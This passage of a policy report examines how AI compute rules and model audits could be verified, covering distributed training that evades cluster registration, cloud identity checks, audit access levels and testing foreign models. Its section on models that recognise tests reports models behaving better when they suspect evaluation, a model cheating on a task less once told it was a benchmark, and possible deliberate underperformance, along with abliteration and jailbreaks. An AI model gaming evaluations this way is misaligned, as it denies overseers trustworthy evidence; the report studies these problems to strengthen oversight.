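The highest figure is the least certain. The simulation takes its efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and no more than 16 billion parameters. It then applies them to models at least ten times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. The rule for converting lost quality into lost computation also comes from smaller runs.

Some assumptions favour the cheat, who is given up to two years, enough fresh data, and sites that always finish on time. The prices also leave out electricity and staff. But the lowest figure is quite believable, because Covenant-72B reached half of 10^24 FLOP with participants whose hardware was only slightly above the limit.

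The prices also suggest who might try. The Chinese universities and institutes in the C4ADS report spent $1.7 million on 56 restricted chips, so a run of 10^24 FLOP is affordable for many institutions. Only a government or a very large company could spend $3.8 billion on hardware that it had to hide.

### Registering clusters by memory as well as speed

Registration rules have so far defined a cluster by its speed. The 2023 US executive order set the limit at 10^20 operations per second, several thousand times the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues proposed. But a training site also needs enough memory to hold its copy of the model, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster of such chips can hold a large model and still be too slow to require registration.

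*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). In the simulation, this change reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer evading registration would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of passing 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half.

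The paper rates the burden on other users as low because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. This is out of date. A server with eight newer B200s has more than 1,400 gigabytes and is about as fast as 18 H100s, so it exceeds both limits. The rule would have required every participant in Covenant-72B to register, as intended, but it would also require registration from a hospital that bought one such server.

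There seems to be no public count of small clusters. The stock of chips does at least give an upper limit on how many owners would have to register:

maximum number of clusters = world stock ÷ registration limit

The extrapolated stock of 48 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026 could form at most 3 million clusters above a limit of 16, or at most 48,000 above a limit of 1,000. The true numbers must be far lower because large data centres hold most of the chips. The table gives three guesses for how many chips are in small clusters above the limit of 16.

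| Share of the stock in small clusters | Average size (H100-equivalents) | Small clusters to register |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 100 | 9,600 |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 48,000 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 160,000 |

A limit of 16 would therefore probably apply to tens of thousands of ordinary users, such as universities, banks, hospitals and startups. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency covers about 1,300 facilities. Filling in an online form once a year would be little trouble for most owners, but inspectors could visit very few of them.

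Even rare visits would be a problem for someone who needs many sites. Suppose inspectors visit 1 per cent of 48,000 registered clusters each year, and a cheat has registered 100 sites under false descriptions. The chance that they visit at least one of those sites is

1 − (1 − 100/48,000)^480 ≈ 63 per cent

A cheat with one registered site would face a 1 per cent chance of being visited, and the visitors would need records of the cluster's work to recognise what it was doing. A cheat who does not register avoids these visits, but possessing an unregistered cluster is itself a violation, and any supplier or technician who knows about the cluster could report it. These checks depend on the government keeping and enforcing the register. If it refuses, a foreign verifier has to look for the chips through the companies that sold them.

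### Following chips and payments

Splitting a run across sites wastes computation, so the operator needs more chips in total. This makes a register of chip owners more likely to show that some are missing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates a register with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. If many chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would be a warning too. Chips could also carry licences that expire unless an authority renews them.

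The paper also describes an existing proposal to allow fast connections only for approved groups of chips, and says this should block the exchanges between sites. The restriction would hamper an ordinary cluster, but distributed training works over slow connections, so it may be less effective here than the paper suggests. Most chips already in use lack the features needed for any of these controls. Since one run can combine different types of chip, older untracked chips and smuggled ones will remain useful to cheats for years.

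Large purchases also leave financial records. The simulation puts the hardware for a dispersed run the size of Llama 3.1-405B at about $441 million. A private company in a market economy would have trouble hiding that much spending from its bank and auditors. Money-laundering investigators already search for large payments split into small ones, and could search in the same way for related companies that each buy slightly less hardware than the registration limit. They would be much less likely to notice spending of $1.6 million. A foreign regulator would also need help from local authorities to see the bank records, and a government that was itself the buyer would not provide it.

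Watching internet traffic is less promising because the sites exchange encrypted data in amounts that an ordinary broadband connection can carry. Limiting everyone's bandwidth would slow distributed training, but it would place an extreme burden on the public just to stop a few operators.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Until recently, a Chinese developer that rented chips abroad had little reason to split its work. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 B200 chips. At the working rate, adjusted for the faster chip, these could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks. The deal was legal, but the American licence threshold of about 760 H100s, in force since November 2026, now gives such customers a reason to split their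 work.

Cloud companies already have much of the evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that their billing records show which chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", also records who owns and runs the customer and what it wants the chips for. Egan and Heim propose that the cloud company add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

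Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95 per cent accurate in tests across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. It becomes less accurate when a customer splits training among several providers.

Warnings from individual companies are not enough. Suppose each cloud company reports any customer that reaches 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. A customer that performs 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at each of four companies reaches the full threshold without setting off a warning. At the working rate, this takes about 1.7 million H100-hours per company and 6.9 million in total.

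A shared register could catch this with very little information. Each company would report the customer's verified owner, the type of chip, the number of chip-hours and the dates, and the register would total the hours for each owner. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. To spare small customers, the register could therefore leave out anyone who spends less than $1 million a year. A cheat would then need about 14 fronts, each below that limit, to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. Because cloud companies will not want to show their customer lists to rivals, a regulator or a neutral body would have to hold the register.

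The register relies on the owner's name, but Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide who is really renting. The register could then treat one customer as several. Kryś and colleagues suggest also checking how much data a group of rented chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. If two cloud companies shared this information, they might find that their customers' machines were communicating with each other. Kryś and colleagues think parallel runs are hard to detect without such sharing and that work on identity checks is progressing too slowly.

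Cloud companies would bear most of the cost of the checks. Tan expects some foreign data centres to switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks, and governments in Southeast Asia to object to American rules for data centres in their countries. The US export control bureau already struggles to police hardware shipments. Tan therefore suggests strict checks for companies on the US trade blacklist and their affiliates, with audits when a renter passes a computing threshold. This would leave most customers alone, but it would work only if cloud companies also combined their totals for each renter.

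Tan noted in May 2026 that renting chips inside the United States did not count as an export, so the bureau had few means of restricting it. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives, would change this. For chips shipped to China, a US rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to carry out rigorous identity checks as a condition of certain export licences. The American government then has to rely on a Chinese company to screen its own remote users. If that company keeps poor records, or the Chinese government forbids it to share them, a foreign register will be missing part of the run.

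### Is computing too dispersed to govern?

*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that AI grew out of ordinary computing and depends on devices, networks, data and software all over the world. No state has authority over all of these. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller concludes that governing AI means "total control of distributed computing" and that governments should regulate particular applications instead.

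Heim, Anderljung and colleagues take the opposite view in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, arguing that training an advanced model is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. The simulated price of $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP supports this argument. Kryś and colleagues add that exchanging results less often does not reduce the computation a model needs, and that the largest companies can use the same methods on far more hardware.

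Mueller's objection becomes stronger as the threshold falls. A rule at 10^26 FLOP mainly affects a few companies with enormous data centers. To enforce a limit of 10^24, a government would have to register perhaps tens of thousands of owners and track chips, payments and cloud rentals. That would put a considerable burden on people who have done nothing wrong, though it is still far from controlling all computing. But Mueller's alternative, rules for particular applications, would not help a government detect a dangerous model that a rival had trained and not yet used.

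The reply may also weaken with time. Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It still thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous number of chips. But they can cross a fixed threshold long before they reach the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, though its hardware would have been less suited to AI training. If pooled runs grew twentyfold in the year after Covenant-72B, they would reach the EU's threshold around spring 2027, and the AI Office would have to decide which of the many contributors counted as the model's provider.

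## Examining code, training data and models

Counting chips and computation shows how large a training run was, but not what the model learned or how it behaves. To enforce a rule that forbids certain training data or requires certain safety tests, an auditor has to examine the model, its data and its code. How much the auditor can establish depends mainly on what the developer lets it see.

### What each kind of access reveals

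*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies the software-testing terms black-box, grey-box and white-box to AI audits. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials other than the model itself, such as documents, source code, training data and internal test results.

An auditor with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a fault exists, but the auditor cannot rule out faults this way, however many questions they ask. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase would almost certainly go unnoticed. A developer who knows the questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

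An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights and can observe its internal signals, so it can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a question would push the model towards a harmful answer. It can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. An auditor limited to queries could collect examples of flattery, while one with white-box access could also test whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics.

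White-box access also allows fine-tuning. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it, and a short fine-tuning run on a few harmful examples can undo the refusal. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, so a government with no access to a Chinese developer can still run white-box tests on the models whose weights that developer has published.

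However, auditors cannot tell from the weights how the developer made them, so they need the data and documents to trace a fault to its cause. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nevertheless treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the system's answers to an auditor's queries are concrete evidence about the actual system. It also notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which is what a developer fears from a foreign inspector.

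### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far to trust an audit, because access alone does not show this. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments in 2026.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | What it can still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
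| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions and a few documents, usually for some weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Some internals, sample logs and data, computing records and interviews, over months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | All models, data and decisions, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
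| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A government that suspects a foreign rival of cheating can't assume this. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify shared safety standards.

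The cost estimate for AAL-4 looks low. Repeating 300 segments of a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B would by itself cost roughly $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. An audit that covered several such runs a year would spend the whole budget on computing.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to assess the whole company, because a developer usually has many models. Auditors who examine only the public product could correctly report that it is well controlled and never learn of an internal version with fewer safeguards.

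### What companies have let evaluators see

In January 2026, outside evaluators mostly had black-box access, for no more than a few weeks. They rarely if ever saw training data or model internals, according to Brundage and colleagues, who knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

American companies became considerably more open during the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, and the companies gave it private information on how they used and monitored AI. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement, for example on which redactions to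 contest.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. They also received company computers and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic does have the right to redact, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions.

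The evaluators formed their own view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. These organisations may consult its internal models, source code and training data, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company under "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception.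 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

These are voluntary arrangements between companies and evaluators in friendly countries, but the evaluators still cannot publish much of what they see. Foreign inspectors should expect less unless an agreement sets out exactly what they may examine, keep and report.

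### Checking that dangerous data was removed

Suppose a developer claims that it removed dangerous biological research from its data before training a model. A law can entitle a regulator to ask about this, but the auditor then has to know which files to request. It would need:

- an inventory of every dataset used in any stage of training, including text written by other models, with a hash of each file;
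- the filter's code and settings, and a log of what it removed;
- the raw collection before filtering, or a random sample that the auditor chooses;
- the final data in the order of use, from the training record;
- the developer's own tests of the filter and of the model's knowledge of biology;
- the same files for any existing weights from which the developer started.

The auditor first checks that the raw collection minus the removed documents equals the final dataset. It then searches the final dataset with its own classifier. To measure how much this classifier misses, the auditor can plant known examples in a copy of the data and count how many the classifier finds.

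For example, a final dataset might contain 10 billion documents, and a classifier might find 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10 million harmless documents, too many to read, so specialists would read a random 1,000 of all those flagged. If the developer's filter had left 100,000 dangerous documents in place, about nine of the 1,000 would be dangerous. If the specialists find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the flagged documents, or 30,000, are dangerous. Including dangerous documents that the classifier missed raises the limit to about 33,000 for the whole dataset. If they read 10,000 flagged documents and still found none, the limit would fall to about 3,300. Such a result supports the claim that little dangerous material remained, but cannot establish that there was none.

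To check that the files it has examined are the ones used to train the model, the auditor can repeat randomly chosen segments of the training run. It can also look for signs that the model has memorised known dangerous papers, using similar papers published after training ended as a comparison. However, a paper that appeared only once in the training data may leave too faint a trace to detect.

Finally, the auditor questions the model about the forbidden subject and fine-tunes a copy on a small amount of related material. If the copy quickly reaches expert-level performance, the original model probably already contained the knowledge. Poor answers are harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, refuse to use it, or deliberately perform badly. Even a model that was not trained on the papers might retrieve them once the developer connects it to the internet.

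A dishonest developer could leave a dataset out of the inventory, and computing records would not reveal the omission because no accounting of chip-hours is precise enough. For example, 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each add up to a billion tokens, which is less than 0.01 per cent of a run on 15 trillion.

Token counts are much more exact. If the logs show a million training steps of 15 million tokens each, the inventory must account for 15 trillion tokens, and the developer has to explain any shortfall. The auditor can also search the code for the names of datasets missing from the inventory, compare the inventory with what is on the storage servers, and ask engineers separately which data they used. Brundage and colleagues also suggest sampling logs at random and comparing public documents with private ones. As with training records, the auditor should choose its samples only after the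 developer has handed over the hashes.

A developer could still invent a complete and consistent set of files and logs. The auditor would then depend on re-execution, hashes that the chips recorded during training, or an employee willing to talk.

### Reading the code

Source code shows what a developer's system can do, including how the filter selects what to remove, where the program writes its logs, and which other systems it contacts. Casper and colleagues point out that having the code also saves auditors weeks or months of work, because they can fine-tune a model with the developer's own programs instead of writing new ones.

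Reading a repository does not prove that its code produced the model. The engineers may have run an older version, or a copy with changes they never saved to the repository. Settings supplied when the program starts can switch off a filter without changing the code. The program also relies on outside libraries and on a compiler that turns the source into instructions for the chip. An auditor therefore needs a hash of the exact code, settings and libraries from the time of training. The auditor can then build the program, rerun segments of the training and check that they give the recorded weights.

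The volume of code is another obstacle. In 2015 Google's main repository held about 2 billion lines, and people and automated tools made around 40,000 changes to it each working day. The code for a training run is a tiny part of such a repository, but a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, would still need 2,500 hours to read a million lines. The developer would have changed much of the code by then, so inspectors should freeze one version and read only the parts that bear on the claim.

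AI-assisted review can cover far more than human review alone. A model can read the whole repository, trace every path by which data enters training, and list the changes since the last inspection for humans to examine. It can also help protect the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The reviewing model could run on a computer in the developer's building and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether any code path bypasses the filter.

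That answer is only as reliable as the reviewing model. Auditors can plant known faults in a copy of the code and measure how many the model finds, but this is a weaker test of its ability to find kinds of faults they did not think of. The two sides also have to agree on a reviewer. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to let a closed American model review its code, and American inspectors would not accept the findings of a closed Chinese one. An open-weight model that both sides could test beforehand seems the most realistic choice, even if it is somewhat weaker than the best closed models.

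### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and deploy a different one. Asking the model what it is does not help detect the switch. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that developers of anonymous models successfully instruct them to give only a code name, and that some models wrongly identify themselves as Anthropic's Claude.

The paper instead looks for traces that are harder to disguise, such as how a model splits text into tokens. It tested this method on ten anonymous releases whose makers had since become known, and the evidence matched the makers' declarations exactly in seven cases, less precisely in two and partly in one. In August 2026, the method linked a model called Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line of the Chinese company Zhipu three days before the company confirmed the link. But it did not predict which variant of GLM-5.3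 the model was. An auditor needs to know the variant, because a safe and an unsafe version may differ only by a few days of fine-tuning.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends hashing model weights to confirm that nobody has altered a company's models. If the hash of the file on a production server matches that of the tested file, the weights are identical. But the match does not show which file the server loads when a customer sends a request.

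To check that, the auditor can send ordinary-looking requests to the live service at random times, run the same requests on the tested copy, and compare the answers. If the service has fixed all sources of randomness, the answers should match exactly. Otherwise the auditor has to compare statistical patterns across many answers, and honest companies may fail the comparison. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers sometimes switch to a compressed or weaker model without notice when demand is high, or update a model during an evaluation.

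A model can behave differently even if its weights are identical, because the developer may give it new standing instructions, connect it to more tools or turn off a filter that blocks harmful answers. The auditor should record a hash of the whole configuration and repeat the comparison after every change. These checks do not cover a separate copy that the developer runs for its own staff or for an army, unless inspectors can reach those servers too.

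### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way during a test as in use, but this assumption is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a test by the institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic had reported a figure of about 29 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The tests differed, so the figures do not measure the size of the change.

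A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, so Anthropic also examined internal signals to see whether awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. It found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an auditor does not know whether to adjust the results slightly or discard them.

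One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When one added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but an auditor who tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its cheating about fivefold.

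Developers can also cause this deliberately. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A developer that obtained a foreign inspectorate's questions could similarly train a model to recognise them and behave better when answering.

Inspectors can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when placed as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It also measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, which any serious test of behaviour should now report. Inspectors with white-box access could try to suppress the internal signals that go with suspecting a test and see whether the model's behaviour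 changes. But Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they know they are being tested. Inspectors can still treat a bad result as strong evidence against a model, but they now need support from its internals, training data or record in use before relying on a good one.

### Audits inside secure hardware

During a test, inspectors want to keep their questions secret, and developers want to keep their weights secret. Confidential computing could protect both, as it could protect a developer's files while inspectors repeat parts of its training. The developer would load encrypted weights into a protected area of a chip, and the inspectors would load encrypted questions. The chip would then sign a statement identifying the program and weights it had run, and release only the results both sides had agreed to share.

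Inspectors might have trouble writing good tests for a model they can't see. Casper and colleagues describe a solution in which the developer supplies a mock model and mock data. The inspectors get their tests working on these, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data.

Brundage and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic covered only small models that were not in commercial use. A frontier model would need many chips working together, and the protection would have to cover every chip and the links between them.

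A foreign inspector has to trust the manufacturer, which installs the signing key, just as with the records that a chip signs during training. The machine's host can also attack the hardware. In 2025 university researchers showed that anyone with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers, as a host has, could extract their signing keys with a device costing less than $1,000.

For now, a foreign inspector should not accept a signed result from a machine that the inspected party has had unsupervised access to. It would be more reasonable to trust a result from a machine that the inspectors supplied and both sides guarded throughout the test. The score would be genuine, but it would apply only to the weights on that machine. Showing that the same weights were in use elsewhere would require equally trustworthy signatures from the developer's production servers, and the two sides can't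 guard every server.

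## Checking how models are deployed

A model can pass every test and still become dangerous if its developer later turns off its filters or gives a less restricted version to an army. An auditor therefore has to find out which versions are in use, who uses them and what safeguards apply. Anyone can test a public service or a published model, but most other evidence is on servers owned by the developer or its customers.

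### Testing a foreign model without permission

A government can open an account with a foreign developer's public service and send the model questions. The answers show what customers receive, including the effect of any filters the developer runs outside the model. But the developer sees every question, so it can train on the test or treat a suspected evaluator differently. The developer's government can also close the service to foreigners. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the United States restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, which would have shut out any Chinese or European evaluator.

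If the weights are public, evaluators can run the model on their own machines, so the developer never sees the questions and cannot refuse the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models this way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure for a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that it had set up the model correctly. Even leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplies lowered scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent.

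CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The table gives one result from each evaluation.

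| Chinese model | Test | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Plainly malicious requests, using a common trick to get past refusals | Answered 94 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | Solved 40 per cent | 74 per cent (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | PortBench, rewriting software in another programming language | 44 per cent | 78 per cent (GPT-5.5) |
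| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, building attacks on known flaws in browser software | 21 per cent | 57 per cent (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3 | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 (best models) |

To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use for students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

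P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts ability into points on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and two used questions that were not public. V4 Pro scored within five points of Claude Opus 4.6 on a well-known public test of software engineering but trailed it by 16 points on the unpublished PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public test, or PortBench may measure something else. CAISI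 could not tell which explanation was right without the training data. The choice of tests also affects the estimated lag. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was only five months older.

The Kimi K3 evaluation was quicker and narrower. The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of the weights. The hosting setup limited them to a few cyber tests. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days might be enough to run automated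 tests, but it is hardly enough to repeat a ten-attempt experiment until the success rate is clear.

### What these tests leave open

CAISI did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service when it tested GLM-5.2, and it warns that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. Z.ai could block requests that the model alone would answer. Still, running a model locally helps locate the source of a behaviour. DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese state narratives even on the evaluators' machines, so TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* concludes that the censorship appears to be in the weights and not in an outside filter.

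The tests also reveal little about training. DeepSeek says, in a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, that it trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies including such text on purpose in the last phase of pre-training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concludes that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. An evaluator who found that a DeepSeek model wrote like ChatGPT could not tell whether the copying was accidental or deliberate, because both leave the same traces. DeepSeek's data inventory or OpenAI's records of who bought large numbers of answers might settle the question.

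Outsiders have similar trouble checking a developer's claim that it made its model safer. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three simulated networks. UK AISI had no earlier version to compare with, so Moonshot's claim may still be true, but the test shows that the model's remaining hacking ability was considerable.

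### Uses that outsiders cannot see

A developer may use its best model internally for months before the public hears of it, so a release date shows only the latest that internal use could have begun. To learn more, an auditor would need the developer's register of model versions, with a hash of each and the date staff first used it, and the logs of the servers that ran them, all of which the developer holds. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills show how much computing took place but usually not which model ran. California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but the state has no right to see the underlying logs. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis that concludes the EU's AI Act covers AI systems deployed internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means in practice for inference.

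Military and intelligence use is even harder to check. According to the translated report in Huxiu, Chinese models can already help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but their power consumption and slow responses have kept armed forces from using them widely. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Public tenders sometimes reveal purchase contracts, which could prove that a ministry had bought a model, but only the ministry's own server logs and fine-tuning records would show what it did with the model. The developer may not have these records, and if the ministry downloaded public weights, the developer may not even know that the ministry uses its model. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to open such logs to the other, so an agreement would probably have to exempt military use or require only a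 declaration of which chips the military has.

Some developers also keep a special version for selected customers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and limited its most sensitive cybersecurity functions to chosen partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Companies that defend networks have good reason to use such versions, because they need to find flaws before attackers do. But an auditor who tests the public version learns nothing about the special one. The developer has the full list of versions and customers. Each customer has its own contract and can test the version it received, so a government could at least question the customers on its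 own territory.

Safeguards around a public AI service leave plenty of evidence, including filter settings, blocked requests and closed accounts. The company that runs the service, which may not be the developer, holds these records. Bresnick counts at least 16 companies based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. An American regulator can't make DeepSeek produce its logs, but Congress could require Amazon to keep and produce the logs for the same model. These logs contain what users typed, so a sensible rule would require counts of blocked requests and a small sample with names removed.

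### Why open weights end the developer's control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. They can also find the pattern of internal signals associated with refusing requests and remove it from the weights, a technique called abliteration. Every copy with altered weights has a new hash, so an audit certificate for the original no longer identifies it.

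An audit of the original model is a better guide to what its copies can do than to what they will refuse. If the original can write working attack software, most copies probably can too, but if it refuses to, a copy may have lost that refusal within hours of publication. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so it regards its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model. Even with the refusals in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, though it refused most plainly malicious questions.

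Delaying publication of a model's weights gives defenders time but does not give the developer lasting control. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights were published, anyone could alter them. Defenders get more warning from the time open models take to catch up with closed ones, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for cyber tasks in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

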